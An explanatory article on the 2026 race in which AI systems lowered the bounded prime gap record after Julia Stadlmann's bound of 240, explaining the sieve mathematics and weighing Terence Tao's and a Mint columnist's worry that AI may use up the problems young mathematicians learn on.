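# AI and the loss of apprenticeship problems for young mathematicians after the prime gap episode

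## What is the prime gap record, and what happened to it in September 2026?

An incremental problem in mathematics is an open problem whose solution extends or sharpens a known result, usually by known methods and a limited new idea. Some are within a beginner's reach, and solving them teaches the beginner how to do research. Early-career researchers (doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and others without a permanent post) often start on these apprenticeship problems. By 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) could solve many open problems, including incremental ones, and some mathematicians began to ask what beginners would have left to learn on.

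On 31 August 2026, the number theorist Julia Stadlmann lowered a bound on the gaps between primes from 246 to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*, the first improvement in twelve years. Three days later, AI companies announced bounds of 212, 188 and 186, and the next day the bound was down to 182. A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint, drawing on remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, saw the episode as a sign that AI may automate away the problems that young mathematicians learn from.

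### Twin primes and bounded gaps

A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. There are infinitely many primes, starting with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but they become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one number in log x is prime, where log x is the natural logarithm of x, so the average gap between neighbouring primes is about 7 near a thousand and about 230 near 10^100. Individual gaps vary widely around that average, and pairs only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13, keep turning up as far as anyone has looked. The twin prime conjecture is the unproven claim that there are infinitely many such pairs.

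A weaker claim than the twin prime conjecture is that a bounded gap exists, meaning a number H such that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most H. Number theorists write H_1 for the smallest such number. The twin prime conjecture is equivalent to H_1 = 2, and each record discussed here is an upper limit on H_1. The bound of 246 means that however far one goes along the number line, two consecutive primes at most 246 apart still lie ahead, though other gaps can be larger. AI systems also set records in 2026 for unusually large gaps, a different problem covered in OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes* and Spektrum's *KI-Modell findet die größten Lücken zwischen Primzahlen*.

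### How a set of shifts becomes a bound

Proofs of bounded gaps start from a fixed pattern of shifts. With the shifts 0, 2 and 6, for example, we look for numbers n such that n, n+2 and n+6 are all prime. Many triples fit this pattern, including 5, 7, 11; 11, 13, 17; 17, 19, 23; and 41, 43, 47. With the shifts 0, 2 and 4, the only triple is 3, 5, 7, because one of n, n+2 and n+4 is always a multiple of 3.

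The difference comes from the remainders the shifts leave when divided by 3. The shifts 0, 2, 4 leave 0, 2, 1, which are all the possible remainders, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. The shifts 0, 2, 6 leave 0, 2, 0. Because the remainder 1 is missing, there are values of n for which none of n, n + 2 and n + 6 is a multiple of 3. These shifts also miss the remainder 1 for the prime 2, since all three are even, and three shifts cannot cover all the remainders for 5 or any larger prime. A set of shifts that misses at least one remainder for every prime is called an admissible tuple, so {0, 2, 6} is admissible but {0, 2, 4} is not.

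Mathematicians expect that for every admissible tuple, all the shifted numbers are prime for infinitely many n. Proving that is far out of reach, but to establish a bounded gap it is enough to prove, for one admissible tuple of k shifts, that at least two of the k shifted numbers are prime for infinitely many n. Those two primes differ by at most the tuple's width, which is its largest shift minus its smallest, so infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most that far apart. The narrowest admissible tuple has width 6 for three shifts, 240 for 49 shifts, and 246 for 50. Lowering the record this way therefore requires proving that two of the shifted numbers are prime for a tuple with fewer shifts.

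A sieve does the squeezing. It is a method that estimates how many primes a set contains by weighting numbers according to their divisors. For every n between x and 2x, choose a weight w(n) that is never negative, and form the sum

S = Σ w(n) · (number of primes among n+h_1, …, n+h_k, minus 1).

If S is positive, the bracket must be positive for some n, and that n has at least two primes among its shifted numbers. For S to be positive, the weighted average number of primes must exceed 1. Equal weights give too low an average. Near 10^100, where one number in 230 is prime, fifty shifts would yield about 0.2 primes on average, and larger numbers would yield fewer. The skill is in choosing weights that favour those n whose shifted numbers have few small divisors. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım developed this approach in the 2000s, and every later proof uses it.

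Calculating the weighted average requires knowing how primes fall among the remainders left after division by a number q, called the modulus, because the weights are made of divisors. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from the 1960s, guarantees that the primes up to x spread evenly, on average over moduli up to about the square root of x, among the remainders that share no factor with q. Extending this result beyond the square root allows a wider choice of weights and so a higher average.

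With the modern weights in their simplest form, and Bombieri–Vinogradov as the only information about primes, the best possible average is M_k/4, where M_k is the largest value that a certain ratio of integrals can take over functions of k variables. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) lists values of 3.986 for 53 shifts and 4.002 for 54, which earlier researchers reached by computer. These give averages of 0.997 and 1.0006 primes. The average must exceed 1 to prove a bound, so on those values the method needs 54 shifts, which give a bound of 270. An enlarged version of the weights, with the same information about primes, later needed only 50.

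Lewulis sorts improvements to the set-up of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım by where they act in this chain. Some widen the range of moduli over which primes are known to spread evenly. Others use arithmetic tricks to admit more weights with the same knowledge of primes, or introduce new designs for the weights themselves. The last link, the search for the best function or a narrower tuple, is largely computing. A researcher can look for a better bound by working on one link and taking the others as given, which partly explains why the problem has drawn so much incremental work.

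### From 70 million to 246

Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım came close to proving a bounded gap in 2005. They showed that some gaps between primes are as small as one likes compared with the average. They also showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 16 if an unproved conjecture about how evenly primes spread is true. In 2013, Scientific American reported that Yitang Zhang of the University of New Hampshire had proved a bound of 70 million without any unproved assumption. The size of the bound hardly mattered, because until then nobody could rule out that the gaps eventually grow past every limit.

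Zhang got past the square root, though only for smooth moduli, meaning moduli with no large prime factor. His proof needed a tuple of 3,500,000 shifts, as a blog of the American Mathematical Society (AMS) explained at the time. Tao and others opened an online collaboration, Polymath8, to improve his result. AMS's *Narrowing the Gap* (2013) put the bound at 250,000 on 14 June 2013. The bound soon fell to 10,206, and was 4,680 when the project's first phase ended.

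In November of the same year, James Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher, lowered the bound to 600 with a different method. Earlier weights depended on the product of all the shifted numbers, but Maynard gave each shifted number its own variable. This raised the average enough that he needed only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, not Zhang's difficult estimates, and 105 shifts. Tao independently found much the same idea. Polymath8b, a second phase of the project, adopted Maynard's weights, used the epsilon-enlargement trick to admit slightly more of them, and ran large computations. In 2014 it reduced the number of shifts to 50, which gives the bound of 246.

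The bound stayed there. Combining Zhang's estimates with Maynard's weights works better than using either alone for some related questions, such as bounding H_2, the smallest gap that holds three primes infinitely often, and H_3, H_4 and so on, which are defined the same way for longer runs. The best bounds on these all use estimates of Zhang's type, and Stadlmann had improved several of them slightly in 2025. The combination failed for H_1, the gap for two primes. The estimates reach larger moduli but cover only smooth ones, and Polymath8b found that for two primes the loss from this restriction outweighs the gain from the larger moduli.

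### How Stadlmann reached 240

Stadlmann keeps all the weights that Bombieri–Vinogradov allows and adds others that the newer estimates can handle.

The divisors that enter the weights, one for each shift, can be written as powers of x with exponents t_1, …, t_k. The sieve squares its weights to keep them nonnegative, so divisors are multiplied in pairs and their exponents add. Bombieri–Vinogradov limits the total to 1/2, so the exponents of each member of the pair can sum to at most 1/4, which defines the first region. Stadlmann adds a second region, where the sum can go slightly above 1/4 provided the large exponents have a small total. This condition ensures that the combined modulus has a large smooth factor, which Zhang's kind of estimate depends on.

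The hard part is the mixed case, where one member of the pair comes from each region. The combined modulus can then have a prime factor as large as x^(1/4), which makes it far from smooth. Neither the Polymath estimates nor Stadlmann's from 2025 applied to this case. She had to prove new versions with looser conditions on the moduli, which is most of the paper's theoretical work.

In the final proof, she raises the ceiling from Polymath's 0.25 to 0.253. Exponents above 0.028 count as large. One or two large exponents may total at most 0.15, and three or more may total at most 0.17. These small changes are enough because the average is close to 1.

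The computation was a second obstacle. Finding the best weights requires integrating polynomials in 49 variables over an awkwardly shaped region, and the integrals must be exact because small errors soon spoil the result. Stadlmann reports that Mathematica could take ten minutes to compute an integral in just 10 variables, and that the time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of variables, which made 49 infeasible. She replaced the integration with recursion and matrix multiplication, but the calculation still took days and a lot of memory.

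Stadlmann's bound of 240 is the smallest possible improvement on Polymath's. It uses 49 shifts, one fewer than Polymath, and the narrowest tuple of 49 shifts has width 240. Polymath had used polynomials of degree up to 27, but she needed only degree 21 (19 in a later passage of the same paper), which suggests that the method had not reached its limit. She believes it could give a better bound, and she proved several intermediate results in more generality than 240 requires because she had meant to go further. She attributes the modest improvement to limited resources and time, and offers it as a proof of concept. She planned to release her code after adding enough comments to make it readable.

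On 3 September, an outside observer posting as theHigherGeometer on Mathstodon, a social network where many mathematicians post, suggested that time was limited because a rumour about an AI company's unpublished result might have made the paper urgent. The same post described Stadlmann's work as free of AI. Her acknowledgements thank four mathematicians, including Maynard, and no AI system. Reports differ on her position. *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (Kowal, 2026) places her at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, while one Chinese report places her at Oxford and another calls her an assistant professor in Illinois.

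### From the August rumour to 182

The rumour was true, and the work had begun before it spread. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and a researcher at OpenAI, described the work to 韩 (2026) in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！*, an interview in the newspaper China Science Daily. He said that on 15 August he tried an internal version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the twin prime problem to test its ability. The model first lowered the bound from 246 to 240, the same improvement that Stadlmann was about to publish. It then reached 188 fairly quickly. The last step, from 188 to 186, took the most work.

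Within days, on 22 August, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that an AI company had lowered the bound "significantly" and was withholding the result to maximise its marketing effect, perhaps until it released a new model. OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August. Stadlmann's preprint appeared on 31 August, and Hanxin Zhang (not the Zhang of 2013) reported the same bound of 240 in a concurrent preprint that Lewulis lists.

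Most of the rest happened on a single day, 3 September. In the morning the start-up Axiom Math announced 212, obtained with its AI system AxiomProver. 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI published 186 a few hours later. Su also told 韩 that Anthropic announced 188 right after Axiom. That figure comes only from a competitor's employee, though it fits with theHigherGeometer's remark that Tao had mentioned a third company. Tao's comment on the day was unfavourable. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same period, along with results on open problems in geometry, coding theory, group theory and other fields, which fits the part of the rumour about a model release.

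A day later the bound fell again, this time without a company behind the attempt. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a set of manuscripts on the University of California, Los Angeles mathematics department's website, is dated 4 September and has the byline "GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), prompted by Romyar Sharifi".

Press reports also gave figures of 220 and 260 for the companies' results. Such figures are easy to check, because a bound that comes from finding two primes among k shifts should equal the width of the narrowest admissible tuple with k shifts, and mathematicians know those widths exactly for small k.

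| Shifts | Narrowest width | Who announced that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 246 | Polymath8b, 2014 |
| 49 | 240 | Stadlmann, 31 August 2026; Hanxin Zhang, 2026 |
| 48 | 236 | Zhao Song and Song Yue, 2026 |
| 45 | 212 | Axiom, 3 September 2026 |
| 41 | 188 | Anthropic, 3 September 2026 |
| 40 | 186 | OpenAI, 3 September 2026 |
| 39 | 182 | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Sharifi, 4 September 2026 |

The figures 212, 188, 186 and 182 are all in the table of widths. The table jumps from 216 to 226 and from 254 to 264, so a report that gives 220 or 260 is probably wrong. Readers can check part of the table because OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* prints its tuple of 40 shifts in full, from 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 up to 180, 182, 186. Removing the last entry leaves 39 shifts of width 182. Adding 188 to the full tuple gives an admissible set of 41 shifts.

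### How much the AI results owed to Stadlmann

Axiom's result most clearly built on earlier work. According to 凤凰网, the company presented 212 as built on Stadlmann's work. She had published a method and remarked that it could do better than 240, and an AI system confirmed this within three days. Axiom also already had some of the groundwork. Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues, in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, describe how AxiomProver translated the proof of 246 into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

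OpenAI describes Stadlmann's 240 as independent concurrent work, and if Su's dates are right, the model had passed 240 before her preprint came out. (OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August but cites her result, which was published on 31 August, so either OpenAI knew of the result in advance or somebody revised the text after the date on its first page.) But the proof of 186 relies heavily on work that Stadlmann, a young number theorist, published in 2025, and would not exist in this form without it. The proof uses an adapted form of her estimates for how primes spread beyond the square root, together with those of Polymath8. It also uses her substitute for the primes, a function that never exceeds the true count and is easier to control at large moduli.

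The new idea in OpenAI's paper uses dense divisibility to address the same obstacle that Stadlmann met, moduli that are not smooth. A number is densely divisible if it has divisors close to any given size. For example, the divisors of 210 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 14, 15, 21, 30, 35, 42, 70, 105 and 210, each at most double the one before. The number 202 is not densely divisible because it has no divisors between 2 and 101. The estimates need moduli with a stronger property, called triple dense divisibility, in which the factors can themselves be split in a controlled way. Smooth numbers always have this property, so earlier work simply required smooth divisors.

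GPT-6 Astra found that a weaker condition suffices. When the sieve squares its weights, two divisor products, D and E, combine into one modulus, their least common multiple. The model's conditions on D and E complement each other, so small primes in one can fill the gaps between divisors that a large prime leaves in the other. The modulus is then densely divisible even if neither D nor E is smooth, which allows many more weights.

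One can measure the gain by the largest modulus for which each proof has to count primes. This is x^0.5 in Polymath8b, x^0.506 with Stadlmann's parameters, and about x^0.524 in OpenAI's main term. OpenAI's proof also has a correction term that uses Stadlmann's substitute for the primes and goes slightly further.

Part of this had been public for years. OpenAI notes that the 2014 Polymath8b paper ended with suggestions for further work, including using dense divisibility to enlarge the set of weights. Polymath had also identified the difficulty, which was that nobody knew how to evaluate the resulting integrals for around 50 shifts. Many incremental problems come about this way, with experts in the field writing down a problem and leaving it for someone to pick up.

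Su described his own role as small, telling 韩 that he knew the background and the standard approaches, that he used only simple prompts, and that the decisive new idea was beyond his expertise. The model supplied that idea and carried out the numerical checks. Su and his colleagues then had the main argument formalized in Lean. The Lean proof assumes known bounds on certain sums over finite fields, which go back to the work of Pierre Deligne, and a list of numerical inequalities that a separate program verifies.

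He considers the bound of 186 a substantial technical advance within Maynard and Tao's framework, but not a great breakthrough like Zhang's bound of 70 million, which changed what people believed was possible. He expected the record to be broken soon, and it was broken immediately.

### Where the bound stands

The lowest bound anyone has announced appears to be 182. If one assumes the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a strong unproved statement about how evenly primes and similar sequences spread, three shifts are enough and the bound drops to 6. Below that, sieves run into the parity barrier. They cannot reliably tell numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number, so they cannot single out a pair of primes at distance 2, and more computing will not change this. Su doubts that the method used to reach 186 can get even below 100. Small improvements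 are probably still possible, but they can go only part of the way to the bound of 2 that the twin prime conjecture requires.

Related bounds also fell. For H_2, the smallest gap that holds three primes infinitely often, Polymath8b had proved a bound of 398,130 and Stadlmann one of 396,504. In October 2026 Lewulis proved a bound of 31,140 with a simpler family of functions. He says GPT-5.6 Sol suggested one of the key techniques and several AI models helped with programming and checking. By the time he posted his paper, Annanay Kapila had used OpenAI's method in another preprint to reach 20,370.

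## What do the Mint column and Terence Tao argue?

In the September 2026 Mint column, the columnist argues that AI may automate away the incremental problems through which early-career researchers learn their field on the job, and supports this with Tao's account of the prime gap race. Tao himself worries mostly that mathematics as a whole will stop advancing as it used to if AI companies solve its best problems and nobody learns much from the solutions. He mentions the training of beginners more briefly. Either worry could be justified without the other. A field could keep advancing, with AI doing most of the work, while its beginners learned less and less, or it could run short of good questions while its beginners stayed well trained.

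Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, helped set the prime gap record that stood until August 2026.

### Two races, in 2013 and 2026

In early September Tao compared the AI companies' race with an earlier one among people. 梦晨 (2026), in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, summarised his posts for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. According to Tao, Zhang built his 2013 proof largely from neglected material, combining an observation of Motohashi and Pintz, which he had rediscovered, with older work by Bombieri, Friedlander and Iwaniec that had gone out of fashion. After the paper came out, people rushed to announce improvements to the bound and, in their hurry, skimped on explaining and checking their arguments. Tao now sees that rush as an early sign of AI benchmark culture, in which companies compete for the best score on a fixed test. On 4 June 2013 he proposed Polymath8 to turn the competition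 into a joint project that anyone could follow on a blog and a wiki.

By April 2014 the project had a bound of 246, but Tao considers the methods that came out of it as important as the bound. They include the epsilon-enlargement trick and an efficient way of optimising quadratic forms, which is how mathematicians find the best weights in practice. The final calculation took two weeks of computer time. Maynard's sieve has become the most widely used method. Number theorists have applied it to many other problems, and lecturers now teach it as a standard method in advanced courses.

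Tao praised Stadlmann's bound of 240 as an excellent effort in the spirit of Polymath8b, and noted that she had worked alone with conventional numerical computation. According to 梦晨, she spent two years on it and used no AI for the mathematics, the code or the writing. Maynard, her supervisor, said that computational methods are one of her strengths and were the key to the result. The same article, citing Wikipedia, adds that she had a first proof months earlier and was working on a stronger one when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish. She then posted what she had, saying she could not compete with a company's computing power.

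Tao was much more critical of the companies' announcements of 3 September. theHigherGeometer linked to one of Tao's posts that day and quoted the phrase "unedifying spectacle".

### If AI had come twenty years earlier

Tao illustrated the harm he thinks such races do by imagining that AI companies as keen on benchmarks as today's had existed in 2005, when Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım developed their method. 梦晨 recounts the story in some detail.

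Within a month, several companies spend millions of dollars on computing and push the bound down to the low three digits. Progress then stalls, and they move on to the next benchmark. Mathematicians come to see the problem as saturated, meaning that further progress would require enormous computing power, and most turn to other things. Hardly anyone is willing or able to digest the AI output, so the race produces no properly written preprint or published paper, and none of the arguments reach a classroom or a textbook.

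Around 2010, one of the few mathematicians left in the area extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of this material. The mathematician keeps the discovery secret, because publishing any new idea would set off another rush by the companies. He or she tries to use it to prove the full twin prime conjecture, fails even with the latest AI, and gives up in 2012 without publishing the partial results. In 2013 Zhang is still working in a sandwich shop and Maynard has moved to another subject. (The real Zhang had a post at the University of New Hampshire by then, so Tao's timeline overstates the difference.) The timeline has only question marks for 2026.

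The story shows how a field could improve a bound and still end up worse off. The bound took nine years to reach 246 in the real history, and it reaches a similar level within weeks in the imagined one. But the real history also produced a sieve that people use elsewhere, a collaboration that many mathematicians could learn from, and several careers, none of which the bound measures.

The story is less convincing as a prediction, because some of its steps did not happen in 2026. OpenAI wrote a paper that explains its new idea, and by October Kapila had applied the method to the gap that holds three primes. So at least some specialists were willing and able to digest an AI proof and publish what they did with it. This doesn't refute Tao, because a few specialists reusing a method within weeks doesn't mean that lecturers will teach it, and it will take years to find out whether they do.

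The story also assumes that AI could have gone from the 2005 method to a bound in the low hundreds without the ideas that people found in between. The 2026 race offers little evidence for that, because OpenAI's proof depends on work that Maynard, Polymath8 and Stadlmann did after 2005. An AI system in 2005 would have needed to invent something like Maynard's sieve. If it had failed, the bound might have stalled much higher, leaving people plenty to do.

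Only a small part of the story concerns beginners. Zhang was in his fifties when he proved his theorem. Maynard is the only early-career researcher in it, and he loses the chance to make a discovery rather than the chance to learn.

### Why good problems could become scarce

Tao's other main claim is about the supply of problems, and he first made it about the Navier–Stokes regularity problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. It has a million-dollar Millennium Prize. On 3 September Tao (2026) wrote that the problem had been on track to become one of the best examples of AI helping mathematicians, who would use AI both to solve it and to prepare the next round of progress. He now thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would instead contaminate the problem as a source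 of further advances.

His reason is that the answer matters little in practice. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and know where their methods fail, so a proof of regularity, or an example of a flow that breaks down, would not radically change what they do. Nearly all the problem's value lies in what people discover while trying to solve it. When a rumour spread a few days later that Anthropic's model Claude had solved it, Tao replied that he was not involved and knew nothing about it, but that it was no longer impossible. 梦晨 reports that he described the loss as an opportunity cost, because a historically fruitful problem would have gone into a viral post about a benchmark when it could have led to the next generation of questions and drawn people in to study them.

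On 8 September Tao (2026) argued more generally that good, fruitful open problems are "now being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. Mathematicians have always used up problems by solving them, but people who spend years on a problem usually come away with new questions that replenish the supply. If an AI system produces a proof and nobody studies it, the problem is used up and no new ones replace it.

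Tao argues that mathematics can run short of problems worth working on even though anyone can make up as many as they like, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Most questions invented at will, such as asking for the digit of pi at position 10^10^10, have no apparent connection to anything else. Others are so easy for current methods, or so far beyond them, that people learn nothing from attempting them.

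This last point comes closest to the columnist's concern. A beginner needs a problem hard enough to teach something and easy enough to finish, so apprenticeship problems are even rarer than fruitful problems in general.

AI may also make good problems harder to find. Mathematicians judge how promising a question is partly by how difficult it seems compared with what they already know how to do. In another post the same day, Tao (2026) argued that AI has flattened the differences in difficulty in many areas, so this guide no longer works there. Some problems are still too hard for AI, but nobody can say where the boundary is, because the technology changes quickly and AI companies don't disclose which problems their systems failed on or how they reached their successes. Tao concludes that the scarce resource is now identifying a promising problem.

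He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians would then have a reason not to share promising ideas, despite what he describes as a centuries-old tradition of open science.

The prime gap race fits this only partly. Su gave the problem to GPT-6 Astra to test the model, not because of a rumour. The rumour that clearly mattered was about OpenAI's result, and it pushed Stadlmann to publish before she was ready. Axiom did respond to her work, but that work was already a public preprint. The lesson for someone deciding how much to reveal is still much the same, because Stadlmann's remark that her method had room for improvement was as useful to a company that could act on it in three days as it was to other researchers.

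In October, Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech that may seem to contradict the scarcity claim. In the slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he points out that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. Because the supply of problems is infinite and their difficulty has no upper limit, the frontier will always keep expanding. The two claims are compatible if few of the many unsolved problems are both good and within reach. Still, the lecture is less reassuring for beginners than for the field, because a first-year doctoral student takes longer to reach the frontier when it has moved outward because AI has solved everything easier.

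### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

The counterfactual and the scarcity claim both rest on a view of what mathematical problems are for. In his slides, Tao calls the past an era of proof scarcity. Proofs were rare and hard to find, and finding one usually took expert knowledge, so a new proof was good evidence that someone had understood something new. Mathematicians built their institutions and incentives around that assumption.

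Tao calls the present an era of proof abundance, in which AI makes proofs easy to produce. Mathematics reached it early because a computer can check a proof objectively, a proof requires no laboratory or outside data, and much of the research literature is digital. These features make mathematics well suited to machine learning, so AI companies invested in it. More and more often, the person prompting a model needs no special expertise, so a solved problem is much weaker evidence of understanding. Tao considers continuing to pursue solutions blindly actively harmful. The lecture itself shows how fast this happened. In *Math 2.0*, a blog post introducing the slides, Tao (2026) explains that he had planned a talk called "Machine Assisted Proof" for May, and that recent events had changed it significantly by the time he gave it in October.

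In his September posts, Tao made the same point with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it their target. According to 梦晨, he also said that AI need not have this effect. His example was problem 1026 from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where AI and people together produced both a solution and a better understanding of the area. He objects to companies choosing to make no effort at human understanding, to work without experts in the field, and not to submit papers for peer review. He thinks chasing benchmarks was fairly harmless in 2025 because AI could not yet solve whole research problems by itself.

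On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao and Maynard, published a declaration along these lines. Tao (2026) reproduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and says it grew out of a week of discussions. He regrets that there was no time for the kind of wider consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June.

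The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and they describe how one used to lead to the other. A famous problem serves as a landmark, and its solution normally contains new methods. Other mathematicians discuss these methods, simplify them and relate them to earlier work until graduate or undergraduate students can learn them from a textbook. Companies that rush to announce solutions don't write them up carefully, isolate the new ideas or properly credit earlier work. If nobody does this work afterwards, the ideas never become part of what mathematicians know.

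The declaration deals with training more directly than most of what Tao wrote alone. The medallists call students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession, and write that they often suggest problems to students mainly to develop their skills. They also observe that, in many fields, years of training have developed understanding and the ability to ask new questions, as well as producing results. They add that when AI can produce the results directly, this can happen without anyone developing that understanding or ability.

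The declaration is limited evidence about training. Its signatories are among the most successful mathematicians alive, and they now know student problems mainly from assigning them. They give no examples of a student who lost a problem to AI. Most of the declaration concerns famous problems, which few supervisors would give to a beginner.

### From the field to its beginners

In July, before the prime gap race began, Tao suggested at the International Congress of Mathematicians that it might be necessary to put some classes of problems off limits to automated solvers, partly, 梦晨 reports, to train the next generation. Training was one of several reasons for Tao, but the Mint columnist makes it the main point and treats the race as a sign of what may happen to people starting out.

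That thesis needs at least four premises:

1. Beginners learn to do research by solving incremental problems.
2. AI can solve these problems faster than beginners can.
3. A problem that AI has solved is no longer of use to a beginner.
4. Nothing else teaches beginners the same things.

If all four premises are true and AI solves enough of the suitable problems, beginners lose a form of training that they can't replace. Tao's scarcity claim affects whether AI can solve enough of them. If mathematicians could produce new apprenticeship problems as quickly as AI solved the old ones, beginners would still have plenty to work on even if all four premises held.

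The prime gap episode most strongly supports the premise about speed. Stadlmann needed two years to reach 240. If Su's dates are right, GPT-6 Astra reached 186 in about two weeks, with little help from him.

The evidence is mixed on whether a problem loses its use once AI has solved it. Stadlmann held the record for three days, and anyone else who had been working towards 240, or even 200, no longer had a new result to aim for. But research on prime gaps continued, as Lewulis and Kapila showed in October. This is probably partly because a bound can be lowered many times, so each AI result also gives the next person a starting point. If the question is whether a statement is true, a proof settles it, leaving only a better proof or a generalisation to find. Even for prime gaps the remaining room is limited, since Su doubts that the present method can get below 100.

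The episode is weak evidence about whether beginners learn by solving incremental problems, though it is consistent with the idea. Maynard was a postdoctoral researcher when he took up a problem on which many people were trying to make small improvements, and he found a new method. Stadlmann developed estimates for one paper in 2025 and built on them in the next. Both did excellent work on such problems early in their careers, but we can't tell how much of their ability came from that work and how much from courses, reading, seminars or a good supervisor. The episode also doesn't show whether something else could teach the same things, because nobody in it tried to learn another way.

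### Was this a beginner's problem?

The prime gap record may also be the wrong example for an argument about beginners. Stadlmann was a specialist who had already published on the estimates she needed. The project took her two years and ended a twelve-year standstill. Her result was incremental in that she extended known methods to sharpen a known bound, but few supervisors would give a new doctoral student a problem on which Polymath8 had got stuck.

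One can answer that this makes matters worse. If AI can beat a specialist on a problem that held out for twelve years, it should have little trouble with the easier ones that supervisors give to students. This is plausible and strengthens the premise about speed, but it isn't quite a proof. Tao's slides describe AI's abilities as extremely jagged, even within mathematics, so a problem that is easier for a person may not be easier for a model.

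More importantly, AI being able to solve a problem doesn't mean anyone will ask it to. The prime gap bound was an unusually attractive target because it is a single number with a public record, lower is better, and a company can announce an improvement in a sentence that newspapers will print. A typical thesis problem has none of these features. It might be to determine whether a theorem still holds under a slightly weaker assumption, and perhaps twenty people in the world would care about the answer, so no company would gain publicity by solving it first.

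That protects students from the kind of race Stadlmann was caught in, but not from everyone with access to a model. Sharifi was not part of any company's announcement when he prompted GPT-6 Astra to reach 182. A competing research group could do the same with a student's problem. So could a supervisor checking that the problem is feasible before assigning it, or a student struggling to solve it.

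## What do young mathematicians learn from incremental problems?

The Mint column's argument starts from the premise that beginners learn to do research by solving incremental problems. In a typical mathematics doctorate, a supervisor suggests a problem, and the student reads the literature on it and works through the known arguments until they can reproduce them. The student then tries to extend those arguments and fails, sometimes for months. If things go well, the student finds a modification that works, writes it up, and defends it to referees and examiners.

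Stadlmann's work is a useful example because the introductions to her papers explain where earlier methods stopped and what she changed. She wrote two papers on related questions before the one that reached 240. The University of Oxford's profile *Julia Stadlmann*, from her fourth year as a doctoral student, lists both.

### Stadlmann's first problem

Stadlmann (2022), in *On the mean square gap between primes*, bounded the average of the squares of the gaps between primes up to x. Squaring makes long gaps count for more, so gaps of 2 and 10 have a mean square of 52, while two gaps of 6, which have the same average, have a mean square of 36. She proved that the mean square grows no faster than about x^0.23, improving on the previous record of x^0.25. At x = 10^100, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound from 10^25 to 10^23.

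In her acknowledgements, Stadlmann thanks Maynard, her supervisor, for suggesting the problem. A beginner can rarely tell whether an open problem needs a year or a century, so a lot depends on the supervisor's choice. Maynard was well placed to choose this one because he had worked on the same bound. The Analytic Number Theory Exponent Database's *Distribution of primes* lists the successive records, which in Stadlmann's notation fell from an exponent of 0.333 (Roger Heath-Brown, 1978) to 0.278 (Heath-Brown, 1979), 0.25 (Peck, 1996) and then her 0.23. It also lists Maynard's 2012 result, which matched Peck's 0.25. Maynard was then Heath-Brown's doctoral student, according to the curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *James Maynard*, so three generations of supervisor and student worked on the bound.

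Maynard's 2012 result only equalled Peck's, so it would count as a failure if the point of a student's problem were to lower a number. The following year, he found the sieve that is now standard for bounded gaps. We don't know whether the earlier problem helped him find it.

Young mathematicians next learn the existing argument well enough to carry it out themselves. Stadlmann's introduction begins by retracing Peck's argument. If a gap between primes is long, short intervals inside it contain no primes, although intervals of that length should normally contain some. This shortfall forces a certain integral to be unusually large. Peck showed that the integral is rarely that large, so long gaps must be rare too. The proof breaks the primes into products of Dirichlet polynomials, which are finite sums whose average size mathematicians know how to bound. A reader can check each of these steps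 without knowing why the answer is 0.25, but has to find out which step produces that number in order to improve on it.

The argument fails below 0.25. The first trouble comes from products of four Dirichlet polynomials, each of length about x^(1/4), which the existing theorems on average sizes couldn't handle. Stadlmann adds that many similar problems have the same limitation, so a student who has run into it knows something about those problems too, including which are probably not worth attacking this way. This is hard to learn from finished proofs, because authors usually leave out what didn't work.

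Stadlmann avoided the four-factor products by using Harman's sieve, which builds a substitute for the primes and let her leave out a small number of troublesome terms. By itself, this would have lowered the exponent only very slightly below 0.25, because products of many other sizes soon cause trouble too. She handled many of these with a new estimate based on a theorem of Heath-Brown. Because the troublesome sizes vary with the length of the interval, she had to apply the sieve six separate times. She describes the search for suitable decompositions as long and calculation-heavy.

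Work like this presumably teaches persistence, and also judgement about when to stop, since each further reduction takes more effort than the last. But this is an inference from the finished paper, which documents the obstacles Stadlmann overcame, not the attempts she gave up or the months in which nothing worked.

### From one problem to the next

In *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes*, Stadlmann (2023) improved Polymath8's estimates for how evenly primes spread among remainders when the modulus exceeds the square root of x. Part of Polymath's proof leads to exponential sums, whose terms point in different directions and largely cancel. Proving more cancellation allows larger moduli. Polymath's argument left one of its summations unused, and Stadlmann used it to get more cancellation by modifying a standard step, the q-van der Corput process.

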